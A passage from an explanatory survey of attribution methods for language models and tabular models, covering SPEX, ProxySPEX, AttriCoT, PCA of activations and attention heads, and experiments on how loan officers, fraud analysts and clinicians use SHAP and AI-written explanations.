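The table shows how many queries a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes if each coalition needs one query. The last column uses 2,500 orderings, the number that gave a standard error of 0.01 in the earlier example of permutation sampling.

| Players | Every coalition | 2,500 random orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | about 10³⁰¹ | 2.5 million |
| 50 sentences | about 10¹⁵ | 125,000 |
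| 10 paragraphs | 1,024 | 25,000 |

At one second per query, 2.5 million queries take 29 days. The model processes about 2.5 billion tokens, because a prompt with placeholders is as long as the original. With ten paragraphs as players, the analyst can compute exact values in 17 minutes.

Grouping therefore makes the calculation feasible, and removing a whole sentence disrupts the grammar less than removing single words. But a paragraph's Shapley value doesn't show which of its sentences mattered. Kang and colleagues mention methods that start with paragraphs and then move to sentences or words. For mathematical text, *SalaMAnder* (2025) groups tokens into complete expressions, which have a clearer meaning than single symbols.

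### SPEX

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, can handle about 1,000 words without grouping them. It relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few groups of words have much effect on the output. The method writes the value function as a sum over all groups T of players:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

Here F(T) is the coefficient of the group, and its sign flips each time another member of the group becomes visible. In the example with "never" and "fails", the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty group, −0.5 for each word and 1.5 for the pair. With both words visible, the sum is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

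The coefficients also give the Shapley values:

φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T)/|T|

where the sum covers only groups that contain i and have an odd number of members. The pair has the largest coefficient in the example, but it has no effect on the Shapley values, for the same reason that OddSHAP can ignore the even part of a value function. A list of coefficients can therefore reveal a combination of words that the Shapley values leave out.

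With 1,000 words there are 10³⁰¹ coefficients, so SPEX has to find the large ones without checking each group:

1. It hides words in patterns that combine all the coefficients into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the patterns with some words switched between visible and hidden. A sum dominated by one coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of words in that coefficient's group.
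3. The resulting sequence of signs identifies the group. SPEX decodes it with an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other sums, which can expose further ones, and repeats the search.

SPEX uses three independent sets of patterns, so it needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n queries for n words. The factor of 5 determines how large a group and how many wrong signs the code can handle. For 1,000 words, the exact number is 43,008 queries, enough for only 43 random orderings. Doubling the length of the prompt adds 3,840 queries.

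Kang and colleagues tested how well the resulting formula predicts a model's output when random words or sentences are missing. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output.

| Task | Players | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film review sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
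| Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The comparison puts Kernel SHAP at a disadvantage because Shapley values only have to add up to the output for the full prompt, not predict the output for other coalitions.

The test also provides little evidence about how the model responds to small changes to the real prompt. With 1,000 words, nearly every random mask hides between 450 and 550 of them, so an R² of 0.71 applies to reviews with about half their words missing. The longest reviews were run on DistilBERT, a small classifier, and the questions on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, where the scores were lower.

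For one question with 128 sentences of context, the group of three sentences that SPEX ranked most important was exactly the set that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions such comparisons because the annotators marked words without grouping them, while SPEX returns combinations. It also notes that the method has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

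A more convincing check uses a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. There is no reason to pull the lever, but Llama gave the right answer only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative values to many words in the last sentence, which is about the possible physical strain of pulling the lever. Removing that sentence raised the accuracy only to 20.8%, so the sentence accounted for at most a small part of the errors.

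### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of queries with a second assumption, that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. If three words matter together, some pairs of them usually matter too. On two tasks, they found that when they dropped one member from an important group, the remaining group was also among the most important more than 80% of the time.

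Gradient boosting is good at finding such patterns because each split in a decision tree builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX queries the language model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the results, calculates the trees' coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the outputs nearly as well as the full set. OddSHAP later used a similar approach for Shapley values.

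ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same accuracy. Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n queries, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for a prompt of 100 sentences. The longest texts in their tests had only 512 words. For 1,000 words, the same formula gives 20,000 to 80,000 queries, which is still a lot for one explanation.

The savings depend on the second assumption. In a simulation where groups of five players mattered but their smaller subgroups didn't, the trees performed poorly. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than one number per word.

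More recent work supports the assumption of sparsity, at least for short inputs. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's output for every possible mask. With ten players, 3% is about 30 interactions. With 1,000 players, 3% would be impossibly many, so long prompts need much stronger sparsity. On the longest film reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 coefficients but left 29% of the variance unexplained (R² = 0.71). *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that most interactions are close to zero, and recommends SPEX and ProxySPEX for long inputs.

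### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, which slows each query if the model has to reason again for every coalition. An analyst can avoid the delay by keeping the original reasoning fixed and measuring only the log-probability of the answer, but this can hide the influence of the prompt.

Suppose the bank's model writes "Her debt is above the limit, so the application fails" and then answers "refuse". If the analyst hides the sentence about debt in the applicant's letter but keeps the model's reasoning, the model will still almost certainly answer "refuse". The sentence in the letter would get an attribution near 0, although the reasoning depended on it.

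*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attributing every step of the reasoning to the prompt and to the steps before it. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one prompt sentence or reasoning step at a time and measures how the log-probability of each later step changes. A linear regression turns these changes into importance scores. One query measures the effect of a removal on all the later steps, so a prompt of 20 sentences followed by 80 reasoning steps takes only 101 queries, including one for the original text. In the bank's case, AttriCoT could connect the sentence about debt to the reasoning and the reasoning to the refusal.

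AttriCoT doesn't compute Shapley values. By default, it removes only one piece at a time, so it can overlook a reason that appears twice in the text, as the resetting rule can. Removing some pairs as well doubled the number of queries but improved the results only slightly.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT with four reasoning models on five datasets. They removed the pieces it ranked highest and measured how much the log-probability of later steps fell. AttriCoT did better than its closest competitor in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On school mathematics problems, it beat the better version of that competitor by between 3% and 19%. Language models asked to rank the steps by importance did much worse.

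This test favours AttriCoT because the method ranks pieces by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The scores also apply only to one written chain of reasoning. They don't show what the model would have written if the applicant had left out her debt. Finding that out would require generating new reasoning.

### PCA of activations and of answers

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An analyst can collect these lists in a table, with one row per token, and run PCA on it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word.

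PCA of activations isn't a black-box method, because it requires access to the model's internals. A customer who buys answers from a company lacks that access but can run PCA on the answers. The customer queries the model on many prompts, uses a separate embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, and runs PCA on these lists. The customer can then test whether changing a fact in the prompt moves the answer along a component.

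The result depends on the embedding model. If the model mainly captures topic and length, two long letters that differ only in that one says "approve" where the other says "refuse" may have almost the same coordinates.

### Finding concepts in activations

Researchers often want a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as debt. They can use it to detect the concept in a text, or add it to the activations to steer the model toward the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both tasks on two Gemma models and 500 concepts.

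Their PCA method takes the activations from passages that contain the concept, subtracts their average and uses the first principal component as the direction. A simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of passages without the concept from the average of those with it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. It is trained on unlabelled text, and the researchers then look for a direction that matches the concept.

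The detection score in the table is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instructions and for including the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
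| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA came tenth of twelve methods on both tasks. This isn't surprising, because subtracting the average removes what all the passages about debt have in common. The first component then shows how the passages differ from each other, perhaps in length or style. Including passages without the concept made no significant difference. With those passages included, PCA can find the concept only if it causes more variation than anything else in the text. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so it may point away from the concept.

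Sparse autoencoders may have scored low partly because of how the researchers chose and labelled the directions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples for this step and got steering results close to LoRA's. LoRA retrains a small part of the model and scored 0.615 in AxBench. An analyst could also use labelled examples to search the later principal components, but difference in means already uses the labels more directly.

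### Three components of an attention head

PCA can work much better on a small part of a model that someone has already identified as important. Language models contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible when a misleading argument makes a model change a correct answer. In their two tasks, the model chose among four options, either to answer a factual question or to pick the best source for a search query.

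To find these heads, they ran each model with and without the misleading text, then replaced one head's output in the misled run with its output from the neutral run. For most heads, this made little difference. In Llama 3, replacing the output of a single head raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average.

In a PCA of the outputs of five selected heads from four models, the first three components explained 70% to 85% of the variance on the factual questions and 80% to 91% on the source task. In Llama 3, the outputs formed four clusters, one for each answer option. When the misleading text succeeded, the output moved from the cluster for the correct answer to the one for the wrong answer.

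Three numbers are enough to describe most of what these heads produced on these tasks, since three components account for a large share of the variance. But three were probably enough because there were four options, and any four points fit in three dimensions. With two options, one component might have been enough. The heads were also chosen for their effect on the answer, so three components may not summarise other heads or the whole model.

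The share of variance also does not show that the three components affect the answer, as the loan score's first component illustrates. Sun and colleagues tested this separately by replacing a head's whole output, only the part in the three components, or only the rest. The table shows the change in the probability of the correct answer to the factual questions, in percentage points.

| Head | Variance in three components | Whole output | Three components | The rest |
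|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 84.5% | +47.4 | +50.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 79.7% | +65.9 | +80.0 | −0.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 69.6% | +36.4 | +33.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3, first head | 80.6% | +28.0 | +29.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 3, second head | 71.9% | +36.0 | +37.5 | 0.0 |

The three components account for nearly all of the effect in every head. In OLMo 2, the rest of the output holds 30% of the variance but has almost no influence on the answer. These replacements are much stronger evidence than the variance, although they cover only multiple-choice questions. They also require changing the model's activations while it runs, which a bank cannot do if it buys the model's answers from another company.

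## How people use these explanations

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still not help the person who reads it. Under the bank's original formula, the applicant at (1, 1, 1) loses one point for missed payments, which her Shapley value of −1 correctly reflects. If a clerk had entered someone else's payment record by mistake, the Shapley value would still be −1. A loan officer could catch the mistake only by checking the record, and only an experiment with people can show whether the −1 would prompt the officer to check.

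### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Studies in which people make decisions with advice from AI measure different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, lists trust as a common measure. Other studies record how often people agree with the model, switch to its answer, or make a correct final decision.

A rise in agreement can look like success when it isn't. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

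| | Right ones she follows | Wrong ones she follows | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 68 | 8 | 76 | 80 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |

The explanation makes the user agree with the model 12 more times, but she makes four fewer correct decisions because she follows wrong recommendations in cases she would otherwise have got right.

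Opinions are even weaker evidence. In the interviews reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP. One was pleased that the top-ranked blood marker "matches what I would have guessed at first glance", while another first had to ask what a SHAP value was. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation. Both studies collected perceptions, so they can't show whether SHAP led to better decisions about patients. A doctor who likes an explanation because it matches her view also learns little from it that could correct her.

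### How data scientists read SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They planted common faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, a sum of one-feature curves that people can plot directly.

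The plots showed a spike in predicted income at age 38, but only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One SHAP user ran a separate test on the data, saw the same pattern and concluded, "All's good!" The explanation was faithful, because the model had learned the spike, but the user was reassured that it matched the data, which was faulty. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

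Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with scrambled feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Only 5.6% of all participants accurately described what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single prediction. More than half didn't understand it at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels.

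Those figures combine both tools, but SHAP users made more mistakes when reading values off the plots and reported more mental effort. Participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. The survey measured understanding, confidence and willingness to deploy, but did not measure decisions about individual cases.

### Alerts and fraud cases

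Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, measured how accurately people judged whether cases flagged by a model were true or false alarms. In the first experiment, 102 students judged ten cases using only the model's confidence score and the features, then judged them again with SHAP values added. Their accuracy was 59% before and 61% after. A further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. In a separate set of tasks, participants reported nearly the same mental effort with and without SHAP.

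A second experiment with 57 people, mostly graduate students, also found no significant difference, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. SHAP did change what people paid attention to. In one case, 11 of the 29 people who saw the SHAP value for the number of school absences mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 people without SHAP. In the first experiment, students often treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct, but a wrong prediction can also have a sensible-looking explanation.

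Students may not use explanations as professionals do. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested explanations with three fraud analysts, using real transactions from an online retailer. The analysts reviewed some transactions without the model, others with its fraud score, and others with the score and an explanation. All the transactions came from the range of scores where the model was uncertain, and half were fraudulent.

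Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, the actual rate, and analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Two further conditions served as placebos, one showing explanations made of randomly chosen features and the other using features with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

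| What the analysts saw | Jesus: accuracy | Jesus: time | Amarasinghe: revenue lost | Amarasinghe: accuracy | Amarasinghe: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| With score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| With score and random features | – | – | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s |
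| With score and irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s |

In the first study, the model's score reduced the analysts' accuracy to about the level of guessing. Adding SHAP seemed to recover most of the loss, but the analysts still did slightly worse than with no model. The gain from SHAP was not statistically significant. However, Jesus and colleagues planned the sample to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of nine points.

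The second study used 500 transactions per condition and found no such gain. The analysts were significantly slower with SHAP than with the score alone, and neither the revenue lost nor their accuracy changed significantly. Random features did about as well as SHAP. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time.

The analysts could tell good explanations from bad ones. They rated the available information as high quality in 64% of cases with SHAP and 54% with the score alone, and rated the placebos much lower. But their decisions were no better with the explanations they preferred. I think this is the strongest evidence against judging explanations by whether people say they like them.

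Both studies used the same three people, who went through the conditions in stages. In the second study, SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the placebos came last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then. That could account for some of the extra time they spent with SHAP.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also question an earlier result that favoured SHAP. Five anaesthetists had predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP values than without either. Nobody tested them with the predictions alone, so the improvement could have come entirely from the predictions.

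### Explanations that persuade

More recent experiments have often studied explanations written by language models instead of attributions. These experiments show what can happen when an explanation is easy to read and sounds convincing, though they can't show how people respond to SHAP.

In a 2026 study led by Orson Xu, nearly 800 laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from AI (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). When the AI was right, written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the AI's answer alone did. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone (DHInsights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). Laypeople also found vague or generic explanations more convincing (MIT IMES, *The benefits of medical AI assistance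 vary based on user expertise*).

Physicians were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. However, the explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

Two other experiments also found little or no gain in accuracy from explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and didn't meaningfully change overall accuracy. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation increased only their confidence. The paper recommends reporting results separately for correct and incorrect AI outputs,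 because better results when the AI is right can hide worse results when it is wrong.

### When explanations help

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people classified texts with help from AI. All three types of explanation reliably improved accuracy at spotting deceptive texts. They helped little with judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little useful information that people didn't already have.

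This may also be why SHAP didn't help the fraud analysts. They could already see the transaction, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect the model relied on the same signals as the analysts. In interviews, the analysts said the explanations directed their attention to parts of the transaction, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to their past decisions.

People may benefit more when they can learn where a model goes wrong. For *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data. Plots of each feature's contribution showed the model's faults, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds. The 42 participants practised on 16 cases, with feedback on the true number of rentals, before predicting rentals for new cases. Their average error was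 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model.

The gain in accuracy is real, but it's unclear how much of it came from the plots, because everyone saw them and no group had only the predictions and the feedback. Common sense about cycling in the wind could also have helped. The experiment compared two aids for interpreting the plots, a chatbot and written guidance, and found no difference between them.

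### Common misreadings

Some readers mistake a feature's attribution for the effect of changing that feature. Sarpong and Commey found published papers claiming that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Under the bank's original formula, someone with an income of 2 has an attribution of 4 for income, but one more unit of income would add only 2 points. The theorems on attribution show that in more complex models, even the direction of the predicted change can be wrong.

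People may mistakenly use attributions to decide what to change. A participant in the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, said of a chart of attributions for a health prediction that "you could target the biggest factors". But a person may not be able to change the biggest factor, or changing it may do little good. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) compared SHAP with an interactive diagram of causes and effects. People using the diagram made fewer attempts to change features that had no effect on the outcome.

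A related mistake is to treat an attribution as a cause in the world. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts long-term unemployment. If SHAP attributes a jobseeker's high risk to her being over 55, a caseworker may conclude that age itself keeps people out of work. The attribution shows only that the model raised its estimate because of her age.

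Researchers also mistake explanations of a model for evidence about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% did this, for instance to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. They also simulated data with known relationships and checked whether the explanations recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect. The explanations often did so on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well, mainly because features were correlated. Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

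### Do people understand principal components?

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with principal components, so the claim that people understand a few components more easily than many features is untested. It may be wrong, because a typical component mixes every feature and the analyst's name for it may hide this. Many of the data scientists in the survey by Kaur and colleagues explained a plot's axis by repeating its title, and loan officers might do the same with a component called "financial scale".

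A good experiment would give one group of loan officers attributions for features, another group attributions for components, and a third group only the score. It would include cases where the model is wrong and count each group's correct decisions. It should also test whether officers can tell what would change an applicant's score. For example, both components that contain debt have a Shapley value of 0 for the applicant at (1, 1, 1), so an officer might wrongly tell her that lowering her debt alone would not change her score.
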